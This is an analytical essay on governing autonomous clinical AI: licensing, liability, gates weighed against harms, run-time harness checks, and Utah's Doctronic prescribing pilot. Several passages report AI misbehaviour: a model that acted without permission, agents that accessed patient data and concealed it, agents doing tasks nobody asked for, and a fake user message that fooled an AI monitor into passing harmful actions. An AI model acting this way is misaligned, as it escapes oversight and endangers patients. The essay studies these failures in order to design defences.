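The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has more leverage. In September 2025, it issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The guidance asks hospitals to set up AI governance, protect privacy and data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risk and bias, train staff, monitor quality after installation and report safety events confidentially. In May 2026, CHAI published playbooks in eight areas, from organisational policy to managing outside vendors, and described them as preparation for a voluntary Joint Commission certification (Coalition for Health AI, 2026).

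Most hospitals would benefit from these measures, since a hospital that keeps no list of its AI tools can't supervise them. But they concern how well the institution is organised, and a well-organised hospital can still make a poor decision about insulin. Neither the guidance nor the playbooks' eight headings include a rule for which actions software may take alone, so the hospital's own committee has to write one. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals would in practice need it if it became a condition for insurance or payment, as accreditation often has.

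### Licensing an AI like a clinician or clearing it like a device

Clearance suits a product with a fixed use. The company states what the software does and for whom, the regulator reviews evidence for that use, and the company reports problems and asks before making major changes. A general-purpose model that can discuss any symptom fits this process poorly because nobody can list all its uses, and testing each one separately could take longer than the model stays on the market.

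Supporters of licensing point out that medicine already authorises general practitioners without testing every decision they might make. A new doctor passes examinations, works under supervision, gains wider responsibilities and remains subject to discipline. An AI could follow a similar path. Abu Dhabi's framework for "AI clinician" systems already assesses competence in particular clinical activities, and FDA is considering its own competency-based approach (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Licensing would also leave the decision to the states, which already regulate medical practice.

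Some supporters expect AI to stop needing supervision. According to a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, AI alone is likely to do better at cognitive medical work than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. The viewpoint's writers include University of Pennsylvania researchers, the chief executive of an AI healthcare company and the founder of an investment firm, and the last two could profit if they are right. Even if the prediction holds on average, a regulator still has to decide whether to allow a particular system for a particular task and group of patients.

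One argument against licensing AI is that an exam score predicts less about an AI's work than about a doctor's. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has also spent years with patients, can see that someone looks ill, and knows when a question is beyond her. An AI can answer the same questions correctly without any of this. A second argument is that a company can replace the model behind its product overnight, so the licence would describe a model no longer in use, while a licensed doctor remains roughly the same person from one year to the next.

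Discipline also works differently for AI. Suspending a doctor protects her patients and deters her colleagues, who fear losing their own livelihoods. Software can't be deterred this way, so any deterrent has to affect the company behind it. A board might also hesitate to suspend an AI that looked after 200,000 people, because some of them would lose the only care they had.

Organised medicine agrees on who should be in charge but is divided on how to respond. A resolution proposed for the AMA's 2026 annual meeting called for the association to draft laws to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers", according to AMA (2026). The resolution that delegates adopted in June instead asks the association to study licensing for autonomous and semi-autonomous AI. Doctors have an economic interest in keeping out a cheap competitor, but that doesn't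 make the objections about updates and discipline less valid.

Clearance also has faults. UpDoc reached the market without clinical testing, and clearance does not establish whether a particular clinic has staff to answer the software's alarms. The stronger proposal is to use clearance and licensing for different purposes. A device regulator should judge the version of the software and the evidence for each use. A state could then authorise a named company to provide that use under set conditions, with a responsible medical director and the power to narrow the permission to certain patients without shutting the service down. This keeps the useful parts of a licence without treating the software as a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act would also require both federal and state approval, but it would call the AI itself the practitioner.

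### Who is liable when a delegated action harms a patient

When a prescription harms a patient, a court can examine the decision of the doctor who signed it. To win a malpractice claim, the patient must generally show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the harm. When the action is delegated to an AI, no doctor has made a decision about that patient, so a court would instead examine the conduct of those who built, configured and supervised the system.

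Suppose the software renews lisinopril for a woman with dangerously high potassium, and her heart stops. The AMA's test of authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm gives different answers depending on the cause:

| What went wrong | Who had most control over it |
|---|---|
| The software misread a blood test it had received | The vendor |
| The clinic extended the age limit for blood tests beyond the vendor's instructions | The clinic |
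| The link to the laboratory failed, and the software used last year's result | Whoever built or maintained the link |
| The software flagged the case for urgent review, and the doctor ignored it | The doctor, and the clinic if it gave her no time |

Courts in the United States may not follow this division. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and can be liable for choosing or supervising equipment badly. A claim against the vendor may depend on whether the court regards software as a product, and courts have disagreed about this. Makers of drugs and devices can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, who was supposed to pass the warning on to the patient. That defence is weaker when the vendor sells the software for use without a doctor.

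A device's route through FDA also affects whether injured patients can sue its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state injury claims about devices that went through FDA's full premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had largely allowed such claims for devices cleared through the less demanding 510(k) process. UpDoc took the 510(k) route, so a patient it overdosed could probably still sue the company. A company that produces stronger evidence for full approval may get more protection from lawsuits, which is a useful incentive but may leave injured patients unable to sue.

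In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured patient has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not cover whether a hospital should have delegated the action, which remains a matter for national law.

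The AMA will lobby for US laws that shield physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, under a policy adopted on 9 November 2026, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. When a defective product harms a patient, liability would rest with the vendor, manufacturer or distributor. The liability proposal makes sense, because a doctor can't inspect a model's inner workings. The shield for declining advice needs limits. A doctor should be free to reject a recommendation she has considered, but if the law also protected her when she ignored a correct warning about potassium without reading it, she would have less reason to read later warnings.

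Existing rules may give clinics a reason to have doctors sign AI drafts they have barely checked instead of openly delegating the decision to the AI. A doctor who releases 1,200 prescription renewals in a shift has about 24 seconds to check each one, but her name is on all of them, and an injured patient's lawyer will pursue her first. If the clinic openly delegates the same renewals to the AI, it has to put its criteria in writing and defend them. Insurers could correct this by charging less for delegation with tested limits than for mass approval, but they would first have to cover delegation. A policy written for the professional services of named clinicians may not clearly cover a prescription that no clinician wrote, so a clinic should get the insurer's position on coverage in writing before the AI issues its first prescription.

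## Combining the factors into a rule for one action

Even if the law, the clinic and its insurer let an AI change blood-pressure doses, the clinic still needs a way to decide whether the AI should change a particular patient's dose on a particular night. The four factors often conflict. The patient may be stable and the rules may allow the change while the only doctor is asleep, or a doctor may be available while the patient's blood test is worrying.

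Designers can combine the factors in three main ways. They can add them into a score, let the strictest factor decide, or apply a few absolute conditions and then weigh the harm of acting against the harm of waiting.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score gives each factor a risk rating $m_i$, multiplies it by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. The software may act alone if the total stays below a threshold $\tau$:

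$$\sum_i w_i m_i < \tau$$

Doctors use scores like this to estimate a patient's risk of a stroke. The scores work well for prediction, where several mild concerns can add up to a serious one. Deciding whether AI may act is different because some concerns should be decisive by themselves.

Suppose a clinic rates each factor from 0 (no concern) to 1 (prohibition), gives each of the four a weight of 0.25 and sets the threshold at 0.30. A newly pregnant woman asks to renew her lisinopril, which can harm the fetus.

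| Factor | Rating | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: pregnant | 1.0 | 0.250 |
| Task: routine renewal at the same dose | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Clinician availability: a doctor is on duty | 0 | 0 |
| Rules: the clinic allows automatic renewals | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.275 |

The total is below 0.30, so the software sends the prescription. If the doctor had been busy, with a rating of 0.5, the total would have been 0.40 and the software would have stopped. The doctor's availability offset the patient's pregnancy in the total, even though the doctor never saw the request.

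*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) works out when a score avoids this problem. If every warning is a yes or no, and each can occur alone, a score makes the same decisions as a set of separate prohibitions exactly when its threshold is no higher than its smallest weight. The clinic would have to lower its threshold to 0.25 so that pregnancy alone would stop the renewal. But the clinic's ratings can also take values between 0 and 1, so four mild concerns of 0.3 each would then stop a renewal too.

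Zabolotnii also compared the two methods on 174 constructed cases in which an AI coding agent proposes to change a file. With example weights from a vendor's documentation, the score let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. With better weights, it matched the separate prohibitions on every case. A model from another company then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks, and both methods let through the same 35 of 79 faults. Some of these resulted from flaws in the test or were faults the checks were not meant to catch, but 16 of the remaining 62 were real misses.

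The cases don't involve patients, but the result probably applies to clinical AI too. No rule for combining the factors will protect a pregnant woman if the software can't find out that she is pregnant.

### The strictest factor decides

Another approach is to let each factor set the highest autonomy level it would allow, and then use the lowest of the four:

$$L = \min(L_{\text{patient}},\, L_{\text{task}},\, L_{\text{clinician}},\, L_{\text{rules}})$$

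If pregnancy limits the AI to advice, that limit applies however favourable the other factors are. The method is also easy to audit, because anyone can see which factor limited the AI.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of guidance for academic medical centres, proposes limits that could serve as the task factor. An agent needs explicit approval each time it places an order or changes a medication list, but not when it routes a message to a clinical queue or submits a low-risk insurance request. A hospital could adopt these limits quickly, but they depend only on the type of action. If UpDoc's dose changes count as orders, a 10% change within a doctor's plan would need the same approval as a new heart drug.

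The method handles clinician availability less well, because a lack of clinicians can be a reason to either lower or raise the AI's level. Strictly applied, the method lowers the level if nobody can review the action. A defibrillator in a railway station would then be switched off at night, when the fewest people are around to help.

Letting the strictest factor decide is still a good choice when waiting does little harm. For example, a patient with three weeks of tablets left is not harmed if her renewal goes to a doctor because of one doubtful reading.

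### Gates followed by a weighing of harms

The most useful method combines gates with a comparison of harms. A gate is a condition that must be met before the software may act, regardless of the other factors. If the action passes every gate, the software compares the harm of acting now with the harm of waiting for a clinician.

The method depends on choosing which conditions to use as gates. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which a system must satisfy, from soft ones, which it can balance against other considerations. A reasonable test is that a condition belongs in the gates if no benefit elsewhere could justify ignoring it. For lisinopril, the gates might be that the law and the clinic allow the action, that the patient is not pregnant, and that a recent blood test shows normal potassium. An age limit makes a poor gate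 because age is only a crude proxy.

A gate needs three possible results: passed, failed and unknown. Zabolotnii treats an unknown result as a failure, so a missing potassium test stops the AI just as a high potassium level does.

Gates can also harm patients. Zabolotnii warns that blocking by default may delay or deny care, and every additional gate makes this more likely. A failed gate stops only the AI from acting, and the patient still needs treatment, so each gate should specify who takes over.

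Some gates also need exceptions. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes writing an AI's rules in a form that software can check. Its sample card for a triage assistant always forbids the assistant from issuing a diagnosis. The card also defines an exception for remote clinics, which lasts 12 hours and requires a callback reference and approval from two people. This is a much better way to relax a rule than using a score, because named people make the decision and the exception expires.

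### Comparing the harm of acting with the harm of waiting

Once the action has passed every gate, the AI can act now or wait $t$ hours for a clinician. Let $e_1$ be the AI's error rate when it acts alone, $e_2$ the error rate after review, $H$ the harm an error does, and $D(t)$ the harm of waiting. Acting now has an expected harm of $e_1 H$. Waiting has an expected harm of $e_2 H + D(t)$, because review leaves some errors and the patient goes untreated in the meantime. Acting alone therefore does less expected harm when

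$$(e_1 - e_2)\,H < D(t)$$

The left side is the harm that review would prevent, and the right side is the harm that waiting for review would cause.

In an invented example, the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a doctor's review lowers this to 1%, and an error does 100 units of harm, so review prevents 1 unit of harm on average. Delay does harm at a steady 0.3 units an hour. If a doctor can answer in ten minutes, the delay does 0.05 units of harm and the AI should wait. If nobody can answer until morning, ten hours away, the delay does 3 units of harm and the AI should act. Waiting stops being worthwhile after three hours and 20 minutes, when the harm from delay reaches 1 unit.

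The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Harm that review prevents | Doctor answers in ten minutes | Doctor answers in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Wait | Act |
| The AI is wrong 5% of the time | 4 | Wait | Wait |
| Review lowers the error rate only to 1.98% | 0.02 | Act | Act |
| An error does 400 units of harm | 4 | Wait | Wait |
| An error does 4 units of harm | 0.04 | Act | Act |
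| Waiting does 30 times as much harm | 1 | Act | Act |

A reviewer with 24 seconds for each case might well produce the 1.98%. That is as good a reason to give her more time as to abolish the review, since a review that caught most errors would change the answer. Review can also make results worse, as it did when doctors edited AMIE's diagnoses and did harm more often than good. When $e_2$ is higher than $e_1$, the left side is negative, and waiting would do harm even if the doctor answered at once.

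The clinic has to measure $e_2$ in the arrangement it will use. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld doubtful predictions from clinicians deciding how to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding them reduced the damage from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions that needed treatment, so passing uncertain cases to a person isn't necessarily safer.

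Three of the four factors affect the formula. The patient's condition can change every term, the task largely determines $H$, and clinician availability determines $t$ and $e_2$. Legal and institutional rules are not in the formula because they permit or block an action regardless of its result. An unlawful prescription remains unlawful even if a clinic shows that waiting would do more harm.

### What the formula leaves out

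If the 2% error rate came from four mistakes in 200 patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 5%. At 5%, the AI should no longer act overnight, so a cautious clinic would use the upper end of the range for $e_1$.

An average rate also doesn't show which cases are doubtful. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) proposes minimum requirements for AI prescribers, including calibrated confidence as a condition for acting alone. An agent with calibrated scores could use its estimate for this patient as $e_1$ and escalate when that estimate is too high.

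The harm of an error is harder still to estimate. In an audit of AI systems' clinical decisions, reported in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinical reference standard. The human annotators agreed less about harm than about the other things they rated. A clinic should therefore try a range of values for $H$. In the overnight example, acting is better for any value below 300 units, so the clinic doesn't need an exact estimate if its doctors agree that $H$ is below 300. If their estimates run from 50 to 1,000, the formula can't settle whether the AI should act.

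An average harm of 100 units per error could mean that every error does 100 units of harm, or that one error in 100 does 10,000 and the rest do none. The formula treats these cases as equal, but most people would want more protection against the rare catastrophe. The damage would be limited by a cap on how many doses the AI may change before a person checks a sample, even if a wrong setting affects every patient.

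An average also hides differences between groups of patients, so the clinic should apply the formula to each group separately. If the AI were wrong for 10% of kidney transplant patients and the other numbers stayed the same, review would prevent 9 units of harm for them, which is easily enough to justify waiting overnight.

Finally, the AI may have better options than acting or waiting. If a patient reports a blood pressure of 200/120 and chest pain, it should neither raise his dose nor leave him in a queue until morning. It should tell him to call an ambulance. In less urgent cases, a safe holding step may be enough, such as repeating the measurement or supplying a week of the current tablets. If $k$ stands for each permitted option, the clinic can choose the one with the lowest expected harm:

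$$\min_k \left( e_k H_k + D_k \right)$$

A holding step often does well in this comparison because it reduces the harm of waiting and does little harm if it is wrong. But the AI needs permission for the holding step too.

### One dose increase in four contexts

A 61-year-old man takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day, and his blood pressure at home has averaged 152/94 for a month. His doctor has signed a plan that lets software raise the dose, his blood tests are recent and normal, and the law and the clinic allow the change. The clinic is rural, and the doctor can't review a request to raise the dose for six weeks.

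High blood pressure does most of its damage over years, so waiting might do only 0.01 units of harm a day, or 0.42 over six weeks. Suppose a wrong increase does 20 units of harm, because he might become dizzy and fall. With error rates of 2% and 1% again, review would prevent 0.2 units of harm, which is less than the harm from waiting. The AI may therefore raise the dose to 20 mg by itself (A3) and should book a blood test for two weeks later.

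Each row of the table changes one factor.

| What changes | Gates | Weighing | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: his latest potassium is 5.8 mmol/L, which is too high | Failed | Not reached | Leave the dose alone and send him for medical attention the same day |
| Task: the increase is straight to 40 mg, with an error rate of 5% and 50 units of harm | Passed | Review prevents 2, waiting costs 0.42 | Draft the larger increase for the doctor, and raise the dose to 20 mg meanwhile |
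| Clinician availability: the doctor reviews requests every evening | Passed | Review prevents 0.2, waiting costs 0.01 | Draft the increase for her signature (A2) |
| Rules: the state requires a prescriber to sign every dose change | Failed | Not reached | Draft the increase (A2), however long the wait |

With these numbers, there is a case for letting the AI act alone only if the wait exceeds 20 days. A clinic where a doctor properly reviews requests every evening, or even every week, has little reason to let software raise blood-pressure doses by itself. The argument for autonomy is much stronger where patients wait months for an appointment, or where the doctor has so many requests that she can't check them properly.

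When state law requires a signature, the formula still shows that the six-week wait does more harm than review prevents. The clinic must still get the signature, but this result is a reason to find a prescriber who reviews requests remotely, which would change $t$ without breaking the law.

### Applying the rule at run time

Nobody will work through the formula for each of 1,200 requests, but a committee can weigh the factors in advance and turn the result into simple instructions, such as "raise the dose by one step if no review is possible within 20 days". The software then has to check the gates and the expected wait just before each action.

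Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, describe software for this purpose. An AI agent proposes a step, and a separate layer called the Clinical Harness decides whether the step is permitted, what evidence it needs and whether a clinician must intervene. Their example is the care of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. The lisinopril increase would pass through the same stages:

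1. The agent submits a structured request with the drug, the old and new doses, and the dated readings behind them.
2. The harness checks that the data are complete, within a plausible range and from a known source.
3. It looks up the dose-changing function in a register, which lists its version, intended patients and contraindications, and blocks any request outside those limits.
4. It checks the patient's place in the care pathway and whether this step requires a clinician's confirmation.
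5. It releases, holds or blocks the request, then logs the data, the software versions, the checks that fired and anything the clinician did.

The harness follows predefined pathways, so the language model can't freely choose the next step. If two functions give conflicting answers, for example about whether the man's kidneys are healthy, the harness requires reconciliation or review instead of averaging the answers. Each check must have a trigger, a response and an owner. Xu, Bao and colleagues also treat autonomy as a permission the harness can restrict when the log shows repeated problems.

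Some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, the AI might be allowed to tell a patient about a new dose only after a doctor has approved the order. Reading an order and sending a message are each harmless on their own, so restricting access wouldn't prevent the AI from doing them in the wrong sequence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that only a run-time check with a record of the previous steps can enforce such a rule.

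The facts the harness receives must also be trustworthy. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must collect digitally signed confirmations before it may prescribe a controlled drug. These come from the patient's record, a drug-interaction service and a source that verifies the prescribing licence, and each applies only to that request. The agent can't pass the check by claiming that it has already looked for interactions.

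### Why the check sits outside the model

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that instructions to a language model can't enforce rules, because the same model that proposes an action also determines whether the instructions are followed. Writing all the rules into the instructions would save a developer a good deal of work, but the model would only usually follow them. Training reduces the number of unauthorised proposals, so it is a useful first filter before an independent check.

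In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after tests in which it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, among other failures, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Giving the decision to a second AI model is not enough either. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which an AI monitor scored each proposed action for danger and halted those scoring 3 out of 10 or more. Researchers then inserted a fake message from the user, which lowered the average score of one harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the score fell below 3 and the monitor let the action through. In a clinic, a referral letter claiming that the cardiologist has already agreed to the dose might have a similar effect. A rule that requires the cardiologist's signed order would still block the dose if that order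 were missing.

Fixed rules need structured facts, though, and much of a medical record is free text. If the only mention of a pregnancy is in a nurse's note, a model has to read the note before a gate can use that fact. The model should be able to stop an action based on what it reads, but not to waive a gate.

### Stale records

An agent can follow every rule and still act on out-of-date information about a patient. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls this acting on stale data and attributes it to the agent's information being only as current as its last synchronisation with the patient's record.

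Suppose the software copies the man's record at eight in the morning, when his last potassium result is normal. He has a blood test at noon, and the laboratory reports a potassium of 5.8 at three. At four, the software checks its copy, finds the normal result from last month and raises his dose. The dose increase would have failed the gate if the software had checked the live record.

The obvious remedy is to reread the critical facts immediately before acting. The signed confirmations in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* expire, after which the agent would have to ask again. Zabolotnii's rule for an out-of-date medication list similarly requires the agent to refresh the list before asking a clinician for approval.

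Approvals can also become outdated. If the doctor approves the increase at two and the potassium result arrives at three, her approval no longer reflects what she would have wanted. Zabolotnii ties each approval to the exact versions of the data, rules and software the doctor saw, and cancels it if any of them changes before the action. Software that accepted old checks and approvals after such changes made the wrong decision in five of 18 hand-written test sequences. The sequences were designed to expose this fault, so they don't indicate how often it would happen in a hospital.

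A hospital patient's record may change every few minutes. If every change cancels an approval, a doctor will have to approve the same dose again because someone recorded a meal, and will soon stop reading the requests. The approval should depend only on the facts that matter to the action, such as potassium, kidney function, other drugs and recent blood pressure.

A fresh record can also be wrong. Reading it again would not reveal that an AI scribe had written down the wrong dose.

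### Tasks nobody asked for

An agent may also do more than its task. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls this scope creep. In its example, an agent that should only route messages infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested.

The agent that adjusts lisinopril might notice that the man takes ibuprofen, which can raise blood pressure. Advising him to stop could be good medicine. But suppose the agent instead removes ibuprofen from his medication list. He keeps taking it for his knee, and the next doctor doesn't know that he is combining two drugs that together can damage the kidneys. The clinic hadn't approved this change to the list, but it was so closely related to the approved task that nobody reading the agent's reasoning would have found it strange.

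The best protection is to give the agent access only to what its task requires. Hospitals can do this through SMART on FHIR, a standard for connecting software to medical records that can limit an agent to certain kinds of data. An agent that adjusts lisinopril needs to read laboratory results and the medication list, but it should be able to change only the lisinopril order. If its analysis suggests stopping the patient's ibuprofen, it can alert a clinician. Vendors often request much broader access because it makes their tools easier to install, so hospitals have to negotiate narrower access when they buy.

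An agent can also read more than its task requires. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) examined medical agents that opened patient information they didn't need and then left it out of their answers, so a reviewer who saw only the answer wouldn't know it had been opened. A separate AI check before each access reduced this to nearly zero for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such checks sometimes blocked access the agent needed. The paper recommends allowing overrides and recording them, because people tend to work around a block they can't appeal.

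### Evidence that such rules improve care

Neither Zabolotnii nor Xu, Bao and colleagues tested their designs on patients. The nine functions in the osteoporosis example are a specification, and the authors do not claim to have nine validated tools in operation.

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, measured the effect of checks before each action in a simulated radiology department. Six AI agents drafted material for cancer meetings, updated follow-up plans and recorded whether staff had communicated urgent findings. They worked on 48 invented cases, 43 of which also had a version with a misleading document from outside the department. An error was serious if it could have had immediate consequences for the patient, such as recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

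| Checks before each action | Tasks with a serious error | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | – |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% | −2.8 (−6.1 to +0.5) |
| Fixed rules and an AI checker added | 13.2% | −6.2 (−9.5 to −3.0) |

The rules and the AI checker together removed about a third of the serious errors. The effect of the rules alone is uncertain because its interval includes zero. All these figures come from an exploratory analysis that pooled the six agents.

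Even with both kinds of check, 17.4% of the cases with a misleading document ended in a serious error. The agents usually opened the document, and more than half of their wrong statements cited it. A rule can confirm that a transfer letter exists and belongs to this patient, but it can't confirm that the letter names the correct lung.

Together, the two checks also blocked 404 actions unnecessarily, out of 595 blocks in total. That is about 12 unnecessary blocks for each task in which they prevented a serious error. This did little harm in the simulation because the agents could revise their work and try again, and they completed about as many tasks correctly as before. If a hospital instead sent every blocked action to a doctor, she would see about twice as many false alarms as real ones and might start approving the actions without checking them.

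The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With basic permissions only, the best agent made a serious error in 7.3% of tasks and the worst in 27.1%. A hospital using a poor agent would probably gain more by replacing it than by adding checks.

Eminovic and colleagues counted wrong entries in invented records, and staff in a real department might catch some such errors before they harmed anyone. The Stanford insulin trial measured patients' blood sugar, but it compared usual care with software that followed a protocol chosen by a doctor, so it can't show whether using gates and weighing harms would serve patients better than having a doctor approve every dose.

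## Widening and withdrawing permission as evidence comes in

A clinic can learn how well an AI works without a doctor's approval only by letting it act without that approval, and patients bear the risk while it does. The usual compromise is to have a doctor approve every action at first, then relax the review if the results are good. Utah has written this compromise into contracts with several companies and published some of the terms and early results.

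### Utah's regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a state suspends named rules for one company for a limited time, under agreed conditions. Utah's legislature set one up for AI in 2024 and created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. Applicants must say which vulnerable patients could use the product, such as minors or pregnant women, and what evidence suggests that it works, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. The office then consults outside reviewers and tries to make a demonstration version fail, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. For the health pilots, the state's Division of Professional Licensing also signs the agreement, because it enforces the rules in question.

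Utah can't suspend the federal limits on who may prescribe, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). The pilots therefore depend on federal restraint as well as the state's consent.

### What Doctronic's AI may renew

Utah's first prescribing agreement is with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose chatbot answers health questions. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All three parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title, and the state announced the pilot the following January. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended by up to 12 more, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past October 2026.

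During that time, the Division will not enforce certain licensing rules against the company, or against clinicians who serve as the named prescriber without dealing with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to give patients a medical record of the encounter. Waiving that duty is odd, because a patient's regular doctor would want to know what the AI asked and why it renewed the drug.

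A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a US network that carries prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
3. The AI asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests she needs.
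4. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only the 192 drugs and combinations on an attached list. The list includes lisinopril, antidepressants and birth control pills, as well as blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

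The signed list is less cautious than some descriptions of it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot excludes pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, but the list includes ibuprofen, celecoxib and several other painkillers. The state's status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rules out "controlled or addictive substances", but the list includes a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. It also includes ketorolac, a painkiller whose US label limits the tablets to five days of use, so a 30-day renewal would hardly ever be right. The AI may well refuse to renew ketorolac when it applies the guidelines, but taking it off the list would be simpler and more reliable.

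Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said the company removed all injectables from the initial list for safety, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This rules out insulin and most GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The removal was a precaution, not a response to a problem in the pilot. Fierce Healthcare counts 191 drugs, one fewer than the signed list. A drug may have been removed since, or someone may have counted differently.

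The design is probably weakest on blood tests. The agreement includes no step for retrieving results from the patient's clinic, and a patient may remember having a potassium test without knowing what it found. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to require access to the patient's electronic record, and compared the AI's information with what doctors usually have when they renew a drug. That comparison is fair for an allergy tablet, but for lisinopril a recent potassium result matters enough that the AI should have to see it. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar point about blood pressure, which a pharmacist can measure but the AI can't.

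### Three phases of review

The agreement relaxes the doctors' review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Level on Liu and Liu's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact | A3 |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | A3 |

Moving from phase one to phase two makes the biggest difference to the patient, because from then on only the pharmacist can stop a wrong prescription before the patient collects it. The later move to phase three affects how many mistakes the company will find.

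Becker's Hospital Review reports that in phase one doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement requires them to check only the first 250 patients in total. The list sorts drugs into nine groups, so checking 250 prescriptions in each would take 2,250 checks. Under the agreement, if patients requested every drug equally often, only six or seven of the 250 would be taking a blood thinner or another drug against clots. Even if doctors found no errors in seven such renewals, the error rate for that group could still be about 35%.

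The agreement also sets no minimum for how often doctors must agree with the AI, though it requires Doctronic to measure this. The state told the licensing board in April that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. The lack of a fixed threshold leaves officials free to respond to problems nobody foresaw, but a company and a regulator who both want a pilot to succeed may find it easy to accept a mediocre result as "consistent safety".

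The state has moved slowly so far. In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one and doctors still approved every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare. In July, Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, had described it as letting a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, which was planned but had not started. Phase one was meant for 250 patients, so after seven months either few people were using the service or the state was not yet satisfied.

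### The 99.2% figure and the first results

Doctronic supported its proposal with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both founders co-authored the study. The result is weak evidence about renewals, because treating a new sore throat is a different problem from checking whether someone who has taken a heart drug for six years still tolerates it.

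Matching a treatment plan also seems to have been an easy test. The AI's most likely diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the 500 visits, so in at least 91 of them the plans matched even though the diagnoses differed. That can be harmless. For example, a cold and a mild flu need much the same treatment.

The results from the pilot's first five months, published in May, are more relevant. They come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since started an independent review. The table converts the percentages Fierce Healthcare reports into numbers per 1,000 requests.

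| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | About 655 |
| The first or second doctor agreed | About 698 |
| AI escalated the request | 280 |
| The doctor agreed that it should | About 193 |
| The doctor thought the AI overly cautious | About 87 |

When the first doctor wanted more information before renewing, a second doctor reviewed the case, and most of the second doctors thought the information unnecessary. Their reviews raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. But they reviewed only cases the first doctor had queried, so their reviews could only raise the rate. They might also have queried some of the cases the first doctor approved, so 91% is the fairer figure.

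The AI was more cautious than its reviewers, which is preferable in a new system. About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents on its status page and rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, but the office judged that the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

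### The licensing board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and feared that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, arguing in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal.

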